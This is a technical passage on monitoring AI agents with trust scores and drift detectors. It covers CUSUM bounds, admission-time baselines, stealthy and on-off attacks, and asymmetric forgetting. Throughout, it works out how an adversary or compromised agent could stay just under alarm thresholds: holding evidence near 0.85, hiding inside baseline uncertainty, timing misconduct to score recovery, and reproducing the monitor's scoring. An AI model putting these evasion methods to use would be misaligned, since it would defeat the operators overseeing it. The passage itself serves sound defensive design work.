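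*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) shows that adding more poison can backfire. It tests attacks on a malware classifier paired with a drift detector that flags unusual files for human inspection. In most tests, inspectors received the 500 most unusual files, and an attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the file was not among those 500. The attackers knew a tenth of the training data and could add only correctly labelled harmless files.

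For detectors built on autoencoders, Yang and colleagues found that adding more poisoned files could lower the attack's overall success rate. In their explanation, the autoencoder has to reconstruct all the poisoned files accurately and runs out of room near the centre of the harmless class, so it places files with the attacker's pattern further away, where they look unusual. A simple average has no such limit, because each poisoned observation moves it further in the same direction.

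This is encouraging, but the experiment involved a single retraining rather than slow drift over many updates, and human inspection was part of the defence. The autoencoder results also do not transfer to a trust system that tracks one number per agent, because much of the resistance in the water plant came from related sensors, and a single average has no related measurements to check it against. Separate baselines for the parts of a trust score, such as permission use and accuracy, may recover some of this benefit if the parts normally move together.

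### Comparing an agent with its behaviour at admission

A frozen baseline for AI agents needs a starting date, and the natural choice is when an organisation approves the agent. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) takes this approach, proposing a monitor that records an agent's behaviour during its first 50 steps and never updates that record.

The deviation score gives 40% of its weight to the difference between the agent's current mix of tools and its mix at admission, 35% to the average riskiness of its tools, and 25% to how far the length of its delegation chains (agents passing tasks to other agents) has moved from the original. An EMA with α = 0.15 smooths this score, but the reference stays fixed, so there is no αT blind spot.

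Fernandez simulated three 300-step drifts, each beginning at step 50. In the first, the agent's use of safe tools fell from 75% to 15% while its use of moderately risky tools rose from 20% to 75%. The second lengthened the delegation chains, and the third imitated a change in the agent's instructions. No action broke a rule, so a system that checked each action against fixed permissions reported nothing. For comparison, Fernandez included a detector with a 30-step window that measured the agent against its own accumulating history.

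| Drift | Step at which the admission-based score passed 0.20 | Final admission-based score | Peak of the history-based score | Final history-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier tools | 256 | 0.217 | 0.388 | 0.270 |
| Longer delegation | 130 | 0.389 | 0.227 | 0.201 |
| Changed instructions | 258 | 0.213 | 0.334 | 0.295 |

The history-based score for the first drift peaked at step 261 and then fell by almost a third, although the agent's behaviour had not recovered. The score fell because the drifted actions had entered the history and the baseline had learned them. This effect took fewer than 40 steps to show.

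The simulation is weaker evidence that the admission-based monitor is the better detector. The history-based score was still higher at the end in two of the three cases, but the two scores measure different things, so comparing them directly means little. The exception was the delegation drift, where the history-based detector monitored only tools and could not have detected longer chains with any baseline. A fair test would use the same inputs and false alarm rate for both detectors, but Fernandez reports no false alarm rate for either.

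The alarm threshold of 0.20 is also close to the scores it has to separate. In the riskier-tools run, the admission-based score was already 0.154 during the admission period and ended at 0.217. This is partly because the riskiness component measures the tools' absolute risk rather than the change in it, so an agent approved for risky work starts with a higher score.

In a further test with a common framework for building agents, Fernandez repeated a combined drift six times, and the deviation score passed 0.20 an average of 126 steps after the drift began. A simple program chose the tools using preset probabilities, in place of a language model. Fernandez acknowledges that an agent trying to keep its score low might escape detection.

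None of these experiments included an agent whose work legitimately changed. If an organisation moved an agent from reading records to updating them, its mix of tools could shift exactly as it did in the first simulation. Under the monitor's formula, the score would then rise by the same amount at the same speed, because it measures only how far an agent has moved from what someone approved, not whether anyone would approve of the new behaviour.

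A frozen reference therefore suits an agent with a narrow, stable job, such as one that only processes invoices. For a general assistant, a single reference would cause alarms whenever the mix of tasks changed. Suppose the assistant averages 0.95 on easy tasks and 0.80 on hard ones. With two easy tasks for every hard one, its mean is 0.90. If the proportions reverse, the mean falls to 0.85, and a CUSUM with a fixed baseline raises an alarm after about 38 actions, even though the assistant does each kind of task as well as before.

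Separate frozen baselines for easy and hard tasks remove this false alarm. Whoever assigns the work has to label each task, because an agent that labels its own tasks could excuse poor evidence by calling everything hard. Each new type of task also needs its own admission period, during which the agent has no reliable baseline and should have narrower permissions. When the agent's job changes permanently, the organisation can approve a new baseline and keep the original, so that later reviewers can see how far successive approved changes have moved the agent from its first job.

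## Bounding the harm possible without an alarm

Tests of a detector usually report how many attacks of a known kind it catches. A Shewhart rule with a limit of three standard deviations does well by that measure in the running example, flagging about 98% of individual actions after the sudden compromise. But an agent whose evidence is 0.61 on every action never triggers the rule. Someone who knows the limit will behave this way, and a detection rate measured on other behavior doesn't measure how much harm follows.

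Engineers who protect industrial plants assume that the adversary knows the detector, and calculate the largest deviation the adversary could cause without an alarm. They weigh that figure against the mean time between false alarms, because almost any detector can limit undetected harm if its owners tolerate constant false alarms. Urbina and colleagues proposed this comparison in 2016, and found that detectors that accumulate past deviations limit undetected attacks better than those that judge each reading alone.

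### The bound for the running example

Suppose the adversary controls the agent's evidence exactly. The measure of harm is again the shortfall of evidence below 0.90, summed over all actions. Under the Shewhart rule, the adversary can hold the evidence at 0.60 indefinitely without raising an alarm, which gives a total shortfall of 300 over 1,000 actions.

For a CUSUM, the bound follows from the update rule. Because of the floor at zero, the sum S_t is never less than S_(t−1) + y_t − k, where y_t is the deviation in standard deviations. Adding this up over n actions gives

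y_1 + … + y_n ≤ S_n − S_0 + kn

If there is no alarm, S_n is at most h, and S_0 cannot be negative. The total deviation is therefore at most

h + kn

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the bound is 505 standard deviations over 1,000 actions, or 50.5 in units of evidence. It holds for any distribution of the evidence, any order of the actions, and any stretch of n actions, whatever came before. An adversary can reach the bound exactly with one action at 0.35 and every later action at 0.85.

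The table applies the same reasoning to other rules from earlier sections, for a score that starts at 0.90.

| Rule | Mean actions between false alarms | Largest undetected shortfall over 1,000 actions | Evidence an adversary can hold indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart rule, limit 3 | 740 | 300 | 0.60 |
| Published score, α = 0.10, threshold 0.70 | Practically unlimited | 202 | 0.70 |
| EWMA chart, α = 0.10, limit 0.831 | About 1,700 | 69 | 0.831 |
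| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 930 | 50.5 | 0.85 |
| Mean of the last 200 actions, limit 0.88 | At least 10,000 | 20 | 0.88 |

Smoothing accounts for only about 2 of the 202 that the published score permits, and the low threshold accounts for the rest. The 200-action window has the lowest total, but it would let through eight actions of the sudden compromise, while the CUSUM usually alarms on the second.

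In 2011, Cárdenas and colleagues distinguished three patterns of attack on industrial plants. A surge attack does as much damage as possible at once, a bias attack adds a small constant error for a long time, and a geometric attack starts with tiny changes that grow, so that most of the damage comes at the end. All three can do at most h + kn of harm over n actions without setting off a CUSUM alarm. A surge uses all of h on the first action and can then add only k per action. A constant bias of k uses none of h and reaches a total of 50 over 1,000 actions. A geometric attack leaves h for the end. If one very bad action can do permanent damage, h matters more than its share of the total.

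### What a smaller allowance gains and costs

Over a long period, the bound depends almost entirely on k, so lowering k tightens it. But a lower k also lets ordinary variation build up in the sum, so h has to rise to keep false alarms equally rare. All four CUSUMs in the table have a no-change ARL of about 930 under the normal model.

| k | h | Largest shortfall over 1,000 actions, exact control | Largest average shortfall before an alarm, ordinary noise | Actions to detect a lasting fall to 0.80 | Actions to detect the sudden compromise |
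|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 50.5 | 4.3 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 25.9 | 3.1 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 19.3 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 21 | 4 |

The fourth column describes a weaker adversary, who can lower the agent's mean by any constant amount but cannot remove the usual variation around it. That variation eventually pushes the sum over the threshold by chance. With k = 0.5, this adversary does the most harm by lowering the mean by about 0.013, which causes an average total harm of 4.3 before the alarm. An adversary who controls the evidence exactly can cause 50.5.

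Lowering k from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the exact-control bound by more than three quarters and delays detection of the sudden compromise by one action. But with h at 14.5, no single action can trigger the alarm, so this CUSUM needs a Shewhart limit beside it. The lower k also makes the CUSUM more sensitive to mistakes in the baseline. If an honest agent's true mean is 0.89 instead of 0.90, the ARL falls from 930 to about 415 with k = 0.5, and to about 245 with k = 0.1.

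Murguia and Ruths found the same trade-off in a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors. Their CUSUM adds up squared prediction errors, so its settings are not comparable with those above. At a false alarm rate of 2%, lowering the allowance from 6 to 3.15 required raising the threshold from 4.1 to 12.3. They proved that the bound on the lasting error from an undetected attack is proportional to the square root of the allowance, so this change lowers the bound by 28%. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that judged each reading alone had a bound 1.28 times as high as that of the CUSUM with the larger allowance. By the same formula, its bound would be 1.77 times as high as that of the CUSUM with the smaller allowance.

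The threshold h has no lasting effect in the reactor analysis because the reactor is stable, so the error from the first false reading dies away. The harm from a deleted database or a leaked file does not fade in this way, so an analysis of a trust system has to account for h.

Murguia and Ruths also point out that an attacker must know the current value of the sum to raise it all the way to the threshold without setting off the alarm. They regard this as a built-in advantage of a CUSUM over a detector with no memory. A trust system keeps this advantage only if it hides the sum from the agents it monitors.

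### Attacks that keep alarms at their usual rate

An adversary does not have to avoid all alarms if the staff expect some false ones. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) distinguishes zero-alarm attacks, which never raise an alarm, from hidden attacks, which raise alarms at the same rate as normal operation.

A simulation of a small control system with two sensors compared attacks by the range of states into which each could push the system. The detector judged each measurement alone and had a false alarm rate of 5%. The most damaging zero-alarm attack held every measurement right at the alarm limit. The hidden attacks did the same 95% of the time and exceeded the limit the other 5%. Going to twice the limit made little difference to the range, but going to 10 or 100 times the limit widened it distinctly. In principle the range has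 no bound, because an alarm records only that a measurement passed the limit, not by how far.

Trust evidence cannot fall below 0, which limits how much each alarm can add to the shortfall. Under the Shewhart rule, a hidden adversary could replace each of the usual false alarms with evidence of 0, but this would add only about 0.8 to the shortfall of 300 over 1,000 actions. For the CUSUM, each alarm that staff dismiss and reset adds at most 1.4 to the bound.

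These small numbers are misleading if an evidence value of 0 covers everything from a rude reply to a stolen customer database, because the value can't go any lower however serious the harm is. Staff should therefore look at the action behind every alarm, even when the number of alarms is normal, and the log should record how far each reading passed the limit.

### When a detector is too quiet

Hashemi and colleagues mention that an operator might notice a zero-alarm attack because the false alarms stop. How soon depends on how common the false alarms were. With a false alarm rate of 5%, 59 readings in a row without an alarm would happen by chance only 5% of the time. With a no-change ARL of 930, a run without alarms becomes equally unlikely only after about 2,800 actions.

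Counting readings below 0.80 reveals an adversary sooner than counting alarms, because an honest agent produces such readings more often. An adversary who holds the evidence at exactly 0.85, as the CUSUM permits, never produces one. On the normal model, 16% of an honest agent's readings fall below 0.80, so the chance of seeing none in 40 actions is 1 in 1,000.

A rule that uses only whether each reading is above or below 0.90 is quicker still. If honest evidence is equally likely to fall on either side, alarming after nine readings in a row below 0.90 gives a no-change ARL of 1,022. The rule would catch the constant 0.85 on the ninth action.

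Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020) developed this idea for autonomous vehicles in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*. They apply two tests to the last 100 residuals (prediction errors). One, the signed-rank test, ranks the residuals from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately. The two totals should be similar if the errors are symmetric around zero.

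The runs test examines the order of the residuals by counting the unbroken stretches in which they keep rising or keep falling. A random series of 100 residuals should have about 66 of these stretches, with a standard deviation of about 4. A repeating pattern of three rises and one fall has only about 50.

In simulation, Bonczek and colleagues compared these tests against a limit on single readings and a CUSUM, all set for a false alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the share of time steps with an alarm.

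| Condition | Signed-rank test | Runs test | Single-reading limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| Readings shifted to one side, with less variation | 99.8% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Repeating pattern of rises and falls | 3.8% | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Each randomness test caught one attack and missed the other. The magnitude detectors missed both because the attacks were designed not to raise their alarm rates. In an experiment with a real ground vehicle, both kinds of false heading data steered the vehicle into a forbidden area. The alarm rate of the single-reading limit did not rise in either case, but the alarm rate of the randomness test that matched each attack did.

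These tests also restrict an adversary who knows about them. Bonczek and colleagues proved that, over long windows, an undetected attacker can hold the readings at the limit only about 29% of the time, and the rest must lie slightly on the other side of zero. For the Shewhart rule in the running example, this lowers the permitted shortfall over 1,000 actions from 300 to about 88. Against the CUSUM, a randomness test would make the worst case harder to carry out but would not lower the bound of 50.5, because deviations of 1.7 standard deviations on 29% of actions still average 0.5.

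*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) avoids the space needed to store a window of readings for every agent by keeping two running sums. One goes up by one when a reading is above a reference point and down by one when it is below. The other does the reverse. When either sum reaches its limit, the detector records an alarm and resets that sum to zero. With the reference at the median and a limit of 2, each sum should trigger an alarm on one reading in six. The detector tracks that rate with an EMA and flags a possible attack when it falls outside a set range, which is 9.9% to 23.5% for these settings. It caught two simulated attacks that did not affect the alarm rate of a CUSUM.

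Bonczek and Bezzo warn that an attacker can change the size of readings while keeping their signs random, so a sign detector needs a magnitude detector beside it. Suppose an agent's evidence is 0.94 half the time and 0.60 the other half, in random order. A sign detector and a Shewhart chart with a limit of 3 would both miss this, but a CUSUM with k = 0.5 would raise an alarm within about six actions.

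Randomness tests are less reliable for agents than for sensors, for two reasons. First, honest evidence is rarely symmetric. In the skewed beta model, an agent scores above its mean of 0.90 on 63% of its actions, so the test should compare scores with the median, which is about 0.93. Second, honest evidence may be autocorrelated or very regular. An agent that processes identical invoices might score 0.95 every time. Regularity is suspicious only if the agent's record used to vary, so these tests need limits based on that agent's own logs and are better suited to starting an investigation than to restricting access.

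### Intermittent conduct

A CUSUM's sum falls during good conduct, so short bad episodes with enough good behaviour between them may never raise it to the threshold. Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018) note in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* that this pattern is especially effective against a system with a strict limit on false alarms, because such a system needs a high threshold.

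The bound of h + kn also covers intermittent bad conduct, since it holds for actions in any order. But it limits only the net shortfall, in which evidence above 0.90 cancels evidence below it. The gross shortfall, which counts only the evidence below 0.90, could reach about 127 over 1,000 actions without an alarm if an agent has perfect evidence between its bad actions. An honest agent's ordinary poor readings come to about 40. The net figure is the right one if good work makes up for harm, as it might for a slow or careless agent. The gross figure is right for an agent that leaks data, because good work does not make up for the leak.

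A second CUSUM can limit the gross figure directly by treating any evidence above 0.90 as 0.90. It needs a larger allowance, because an honest agent's shortfalls average 0.4 standard deviations per action when higher evidence can't offset them. With an allowance of 0.6, the bound over 1,000 actions would be about 60.

Kurt and colleagues propose two additions to the CUSUM. One is a Shewhart rule applied to the likelihood ratio, since good behaviour afterwards cannot undo its alarm. The other is a chi-squared test, which sorts recent observations into bins and compares the count in each with the count expected in normal operation:

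χ² = Σ (N_i − Lp_i)² / (Lp_i)

Here L is the number of recent observations, N_i is the number of those in bin i, and p_i is the probability of that bin under normal behavior. The test doesn't require a model of the attack, so it can also catch lasting changes smaller than those the CUSUM was designed for. The system raises an alarm as soon as any of the three detectors does.

The combination of CUSUM, Shewhart and chi-squared detectors was tested on a simulated power grid with 23 meters, using five equally likely bins and the last 80 observations. An attack counted as missed if it went undetected for 50 time steps. For an intermittent attack, the combination missed far fewer attacks than the CUSUM alone when false alarms were rare. When false alarms were frequent, it gave almost no improvement, because the Shewhart limit stayed at a high fixed value while the CUSUM's threshold came down.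 The chi-squared test accounted for the improvement on very small, persistent attacks. For the weakest false data in one comparison, the average detection delay fell from 48 time steps to 39. Ordinary attacks took slightly longer to detect, because the three detectors together had to stay within one false alarm rate.

With the same settings, the chi-squared test would take about 23 actions to catch an agent that held its evidence at exactly 0.85, because by then far too many of the last 80 readings would be in one bin.

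### The limit for any detector

An adversary can defeat all these tests of regularity by keeping the usual variation and shifting the whole distribution very slightly. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies such an adversary, who knows how rare the defender wants false alarms to be and uses that knowledge to choose how small to make the change.

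The familiar formula for delay, ln(ARL)/I, breaks down here. It assumes a fixed change and a very long ARL. For a fall of 0.05 standard deviations and an ARL of 1,000, it gives a delay of about 5,500 actions, although a detector that raises false alarms every 1,000 actions would not stay silent for that long. Ramtin and colleagues prove that older approximations for the CUSUM become exact as the change shrinks. For a shift in a normal mean, they are

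ARL ≈ (e^b − b − 1) / I

delay ≈ (b − 1 + e^(−b)) / I

where b is the alarm threshold for the summed log-likelihood ratios. They give a delay of about 430 actions in the same example.

If I stays fixed, b grows with the logarithm of the ARL, and so does the delay. If the adversary makes I smaller in proportion to 1/ARL, b stays the same and the delay grows in proportion to the ARL. Against such an adversary, which Ramtin and colleagues call covert, detection takes about as long as a false alarm takes to occur, so an alarm is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

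They define total damage as the delay multiplied by a quantity that increases with the difference between normal and changed behaviour. If that quantity is the fall in mean evidence, the formulas give the most damaging fall for each ARL. The table shows the result for the best possible detector, one tuned to exactly that fall.

| ARL | Most damaging fall in mean evidence | Detection delay | Total shortfall before the alarm |
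|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 233 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.0033 | 2,330 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 23,300 | 24 |

Undetected harm grows with the square root of the ARL, so making false alarms 100 times rarer allows ten times as much harm. No detector can do better in the worst case, but bad tuning makes it much worse. At an ARL of 10,000, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 allows average harm of up to 29, while one with k = 0.1 allows about 11.

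The square root arises because a constant fall produces a total shortfall proportional to the number of actions, n, while the ordinary variation in the total grows only as √n. In the running example, that variation has a standard deviation of about 3.2 over 1,000 actions, so an adversary can hide a shortfall of roughly this size. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (2019) reports a similar limit for network traffic, where someone who speeds up or slows down a stream of N packets stays covert if the relative change is of the order of 1/√N.

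A defender can use the same arithmetic. An agent that stays at 0.85 for 1,000 actions has a total shortfall of 50, which is 16 times the ordinary variation. Even simply comparing its mean over those actions with the original baseline would reveal the shortfall.

That comparison depends on an accurate baseline, however. If the true normal mean could be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.91, an adversary can hide a fall of 0.01 per action within that uncertainty, for a total of 10 over 1,000 actions and 100 over 10,000. This harm grows in proportion to the number of actions, so over long periods it exceeds the harm hidden in the noise. Beyond a certain point, collecting more clean data about normal behaviour, or matching the baseline better to the agent's tasks, reduces undetected harm more than improving the detector does.

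### From plants to agents

The bound of h + kn applies unchanged to trust scores because it depends only on the evidence and the update rule. The distinction between zero-alarm and hidden attacks also applies.

In a plant, a model based on physical laws predicts each reading from the control inputs and earlier readings, so the detector has to deal only with the small error that remains. An agent's behaviour usually has no such laws, so its baseline is an average, and everything that makes one task harder than another counts as noise. This noise increases the harm possible without an alarm, because the bound in units of evidence is σ(h + kn), where σ is the standard deviation of normal evidence. If labels for the type of task explained half of the variance in the running example, σ would fall from 0.10 to 0.07, and the bound over 1,000 actions would fall from 50.5 to about 36.

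A compromised agent also differs from the attacker in the plant studies, who can read and replace every sensor value and so cancel the noise completely. The agent chooses its actions, but something else scores them. If an independent monitor adds errors that the agent cannot predict, the figures for ordinary noise are more realistic than those for exact control. If the agent can reproduce the monitor's scoring and test actions before taking them, the designer should assume exact control.

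Finally, a plant's operators usually know which physical quantity must stay within safe limits, and can calculate how much a false reading would change the pressure or temperature. A shortfall in evidence, by contrast, measures harm only as well as the monitor does. An action that leaks a customer's file but scores 0.95 adds nothing to any total in this section, so the designer has to limit that kind of harm separately, by restricting what the agent can access.

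## Setting how fast trust falls and recovers

A party often cannot see the detector that monitors it, but it can usually see its own trust score or infer it from what it is allowed to do. It can then time its bad actions to the score's recovery. The speeds at which the score falls and recovers therefore determine how much bad conduct such a party can get away with, and how long an honest party stays restricted after a monitor's mistake.

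### On-off behaviour

The simplest case of on-off behaviour, or alternating good and bad conduct, has evidence of 1 for each good action and 0 for each bad one. If a share p of a party's actions is bad, its EMA averages 1 − p in the long run, because an EMA weights good and bad evidence equally. The party keeps its access while that average is above the threshold θ, so it can misbehave on a share of nearly

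1 − θ

of its actions, forever. With a threshold of 0.70, that is nearly 30%.

The true limit is slightly lower because the score dips after each bad action. With α = 0.10, an agent can make every fourth action bad while its score moves between 0.71 and 0.79. With α = 0.02, it can make two in every seven bad, or 29%, so heavier smoothing brings the limit closer to 30%. If good actions score 0.90 on average, as in the running example, the limit falls to 1 − 0.70/0.90, or 22%. The limit is also lower for an attacker that groups its bad actions together. With α = 0.10, three bad actions in a row have to be followed by about 20 perfect ones, which lowers the bad share to 13%.

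Lifetime averages have the same weakness. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (Kang and Wu, 2014) studies video streaming in which viewers' computers pass pieces of video to one another and some deliberately corrupt them. A common score is the fraction of a computer's sent pieces that were clean. In a simulation of 50 exchanges, a computer that corrupted 20% of its pieces kept a score above 0.8, and one that corrupted half stayed above 0.5.

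### Forgetting good and bad conduct at different rates

Many reputation systems count good and bad outcomes, G and B, and publish the expected value of a beta distribution:

(G + 1) / (G + B + 2)

ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that this model assumes each party has a fixed probability of success. If a party with a long good record starts behaving badly, its score falls slowly. After 1,000 good actions, a party could commit 428 bad ones in a row before its score fell below 0.70.

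*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes a forgetting factor, λ. The system multiplies its counts of good and bad outcomes by λ before adding each new outcome, so old outcomes fade. With λ = 0.90, the counts never total more than 10, and the third bad action in a row brings the score below 0.70, even after a perfect record. The best λ depends on how often behaviour changes, since a low value makes the score react quickly but leaves few outcomes to average.

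A forgetting factor does little to prevent on-off behaviour because good and bad outcomes still fade at the same rate. The score is an exponential moving average with α = 1 − λ, pulled slightly towards 0.5. With λ = 0.90, this pull lowers the tolerated share of bad actions from 30% to about 26%.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2006), in *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, proposed adaptive forgetting for networks in which devices relay each other's messages. The forgetting factor depends on the party's current standing, so the record of a trusted party fades quickly and that of a distrusted party fades slowly. Suppose λ is 0.90 while the score is at least 0.5 and 0.99 below that. After 100 bad actions, an agent needs 48 good ones to get back to 0.5, compared with 7 if λ had stayed at 0.90. (These figures leave out the constants 1 and 2 in the formula.)

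But a party that keeps its score at or above 0.5 never triggers the slower rate. Short bad spells also bring little penalty, because the bad count has not had time to build up. In the same example, an agent with eight bad actions is back at 0.5 after two good ones. So adaptive forgetting mainly penalizes long bad spells, which other detectors would find anyway.

Kang and Wu used two different remedies together. Their system forgets clean pieces faster than corrupted ones, and its score is

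e^(−ρB) · G / (G + η)

where ρ and η are positive constants. They showed that if ρ is greater than ln(1 + 1/η), a run of corrupted pieces lowers the score by more than an equally long run of clean ones would raise it. (This holds once a computer has sent at least η clean pieces.) They used η = 1 and ρ = ln 2, so each corrupted piece halves the score. A computer that corrupted half of its pieces fell below 0.1 within 10 exchanges.

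The same formula heavily penalises honest parties. If a congested connection damages 10% of a computer's pieces, its score after 50 exchanges is about 0.03 unless the system forgets some of the damaged pieces. To keep that computer above 0.70, the system would have to forget damaged pieces after about five exchanges, which would again let computers misbehave on and off with little penalty. Kang and Wu partly compensate for this with two thresholds. A computer always deals with peers that score at least 0.9, never with those below 0.5, and half of the time with those in between. In their simulations, two thresholds gave a higher data rate than a single threshold of 0.8, especially on poor connections.

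### Current conduct, history and direction of change

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, borrowed an idea from industrial controllers, which respond to the current error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. For each time interval, TrustGuard calculates

score = aR + bH + g(R − H)

R is the average rating in the current interval, H summarises earlier intervals, and a and b are their weights. The weight g is small when conduct is improving (R above H) and larger when it is worsening.

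In one experiment, a was 0.2, b was 0.8, and g was 0.05 for improvements and 0.2 for declines. Collecting the terms gives a score of 0.4R + 0.6H when conduct gets worse and 0.25R + 0.75H when it improves. The third term therefore makes declines count for more than improvements.

Srivatsa and colleagues also suggested a pessimistic way to calculate H, in which each past interval has a weight of 1/R. This turns H into the harmonic mean. For nine intervals at 1.0 and one at 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.91 and the harmonic mean is 0.53. (A rating of exactly 0 needs a small floor to avoid division by zero.)

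The measure of success is how far a malicious party's average trust score falls below its average conduct. A larger gap means the party had to do more good work for the trust it later misused. If the score is an ordinary average, the gap is zero whatever the pattern of conduct. If only the history term H is an ordinary mean, the unequal values of g can lower the average score by at most 0.075, so a larger penalty has to come from the pessimistic history.

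The length of the history also affects how heavily attackers are penalized. For attackers that switched between good and bad conduct every 10 intervals, histories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals imposed penalties in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. The penalty jumps when the history is longer than the attacker's cycle, because the last bad spell is still on record when the attacker tries to regain trust. Srivatsa and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the history length would match its cycle to it.

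Keeping a long history for every party takes a lot of storage, so TrustGuard groups older intervals together. It keeps one value for the latest interval, one for the two before it, one for the four before those, and so on. Eight values cover about 256 intervals. With an ungrouped history of 10 intervals, a party that had behaved badly for 100 intervals recovered in 10 more. The grouped history prevented this, although any party can still push its bad behavior out of the history by behaving well for 256 intervals.

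### What asymmetry costs honest parties

The most direct remedy is an EMA that gives bad evidence more weight than good. Salimitari and colleagues tested an extreme version on a simulated network of 100 connected devices. In their version, the weight of new evidence depends on whether the score and the new evidence are each above a threshold.

| Score so far | New evidence | Weight of new evidence |
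|---|---|---|
| Above threshold | Above threshold | 0.99 |
| Above threshold | Below threshold | 0.999 |
| Below threshold | Above threshold | 0.001 |
| Below threshold | Below threshold | 0.001 |

The attacker behaved well for 100 time slots and attacked for 50, repeated this once, and then stopped attacking. The ordinary EMA recovered whenever an attack paused, but the asymmetric score was still low at the end, 200 slots after the last attack.

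With these weights, a trusted party's score has almost no smoothing. In the running example, one false zero would take an honest agent from 0.90 to almost 0, and the agent would then need about 1,500 good actions to get back to 0.70. Salimitari and colleagues score the combined data from all 100 devices, so a single wrong reading does less damage in their system. They suggest milder weights for noisy networks.

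Another flaw in the last row of the table is that further bad conduct barely lowers a score that is already low. If an agent's first bad action earns 0.69 and the next 100 earn 0, its score is still 0.62. The weight in that row should be much larger.

Milder weights also have a cost, which is easy to calculate for yes-or-no evidence. Let w_b be the weight of a bad outcome and w_g the weight of a good one. On average, good outcomes raise the score by (1 − p)w_g(1 − s) per action and bad ones lower it by p·w_b·s. The two balance when

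s = (1 − p) / (1 − p + κp)

where κ = w_b/w_g. Only the ratio of the weights affects the long-run average. With weights of 0.30 for bad outcomes and 0.05 for good ones, κ is 6. An honest agent with 10% bad outcomes then averages 0.60 instead of 0.90, and one with 30% averages 0.28 instead of 0.70.

| Ratio κ | Average score, 2% bad | 5% bad | 10% bad | 30% bad | Bad share that averages 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
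| 1 (ordinary EMA) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 18% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 2.1% |

The last column shows that an attacker who wants to average 0.70 can misbehave on 30% of actions under an ordinary EMA but on only 6.7% when κ is 6. The formula scores an honest agent with a difficult job the same way, so one that fails on 10% of its tasks loses access.

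A designer can turn the formula round to choose κ. For a threshold θ and a maximum acceptable bad share p,

κ = (1 − θ)(1 − p) / (θp)

With θ = 0.70 and p = 10%, κ is 3.9. An honest agent with 5% bad outcomes would average 0.83, which leaves some margin above θ.

The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. With a weight of 0.30, any bad outcome takes a score below 0.70 unless the score was exactly 1, so honest agents would lose access briefly after every failure. Weights of 0.10 and 0.026 have almost the same ratio, but one bad outcome lowers a score of 0.83 only to 0.75.

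Asymmetric weighting lowers an agent's score less when its evidence varies little. If the heavier weight applies whenever new evidence is below the current score, then with κ = 6 the normal agent in the running example averages about 0.83, which is 0.07 below its true mean. An agent whose evidence varied twice as much would average about 0.14 below its true mean. Two agents with the same average conduct can therefore get quite different scores, and the owner of the more erratic one may reasonably ask for an explanation.

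Ziauddin, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things*, argue against weighting recent conduct heavily, because a few technical failures can make a good service provider look malicious and a few good transactions can let a malicious one regain trust. They lengthen the time window until it contains enough transactions and reduce the effect of the latest ones. They report about 44% better accuracy than earlier methods at identifying on-off attackers. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, instead propose a recovery rule meant to separate temporary errors from disguised misconduct. The two are much easier to tell apart when the evidence includes a likely cause, such as a network fault, than when only the score is available.

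### Asymmetry only after an alarm

A system could avoid most of the harm to honest parties by using an ordinary EMA until a detector finds a change, and only then switching to asymmetric weights. Butt (2026) tested this in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, using records from Bitcoin-OTC and Bitcoin-Alpha, two networks in which traders rated each other from −10 to +10.

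Butt first reduces each rating to yes or no: positive ratings count as 1 and all others as 0. On Bitcoin-OTC, 90% of ratings are positive. A CUSUM then adds up log-likelihood ratios for a fall in that share from 90% to 70%. Each bad rating adds

ln(0.30/0.10) = +1.10

and each good rating adds

ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25

The alarm threshold is 3. Three bad ratings in a row raise the sum from zero to 3.30 and set off the alarm. If one good rating comes among the three bad ones, the sum still reaches 3.04, but with two good ratings it reaches only 2.79, and it takes a fourth bad rating to set off the alarm.

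Before an alarm, the trust score is an exponential moving average in which each new rating has a weight of 0.10. An alarm permanently flags the party. After that, bad ratings have a weight of 0.30 and good ones 0.05, and the published score can't exceed 0.30. If a system grants access at any threshold above 0.30, this cap alone keeps a flagged party out, and the unequal weights affect only how flagged parties rank against others with low scores.

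This CUSUM also limits on-off behaviour. The sum has no upward trend unless more than 18.6% of ratings are bad, so a party that spaces out its bad actions can stay just below that share without an alarm. Over any n ratings, the number of bad ones without an alarm is at most

2.2 + 0.186n

or 188 in 1,000. That is better than the 30% that an ordinary average with a threshold of 0.70 allows, but much worse than the 6.7% for weights of 0.30 and 0.05 used all the time. In return, an honest party with 10% bad ratings keeps its average of 0.90 until a false alarm occurs.

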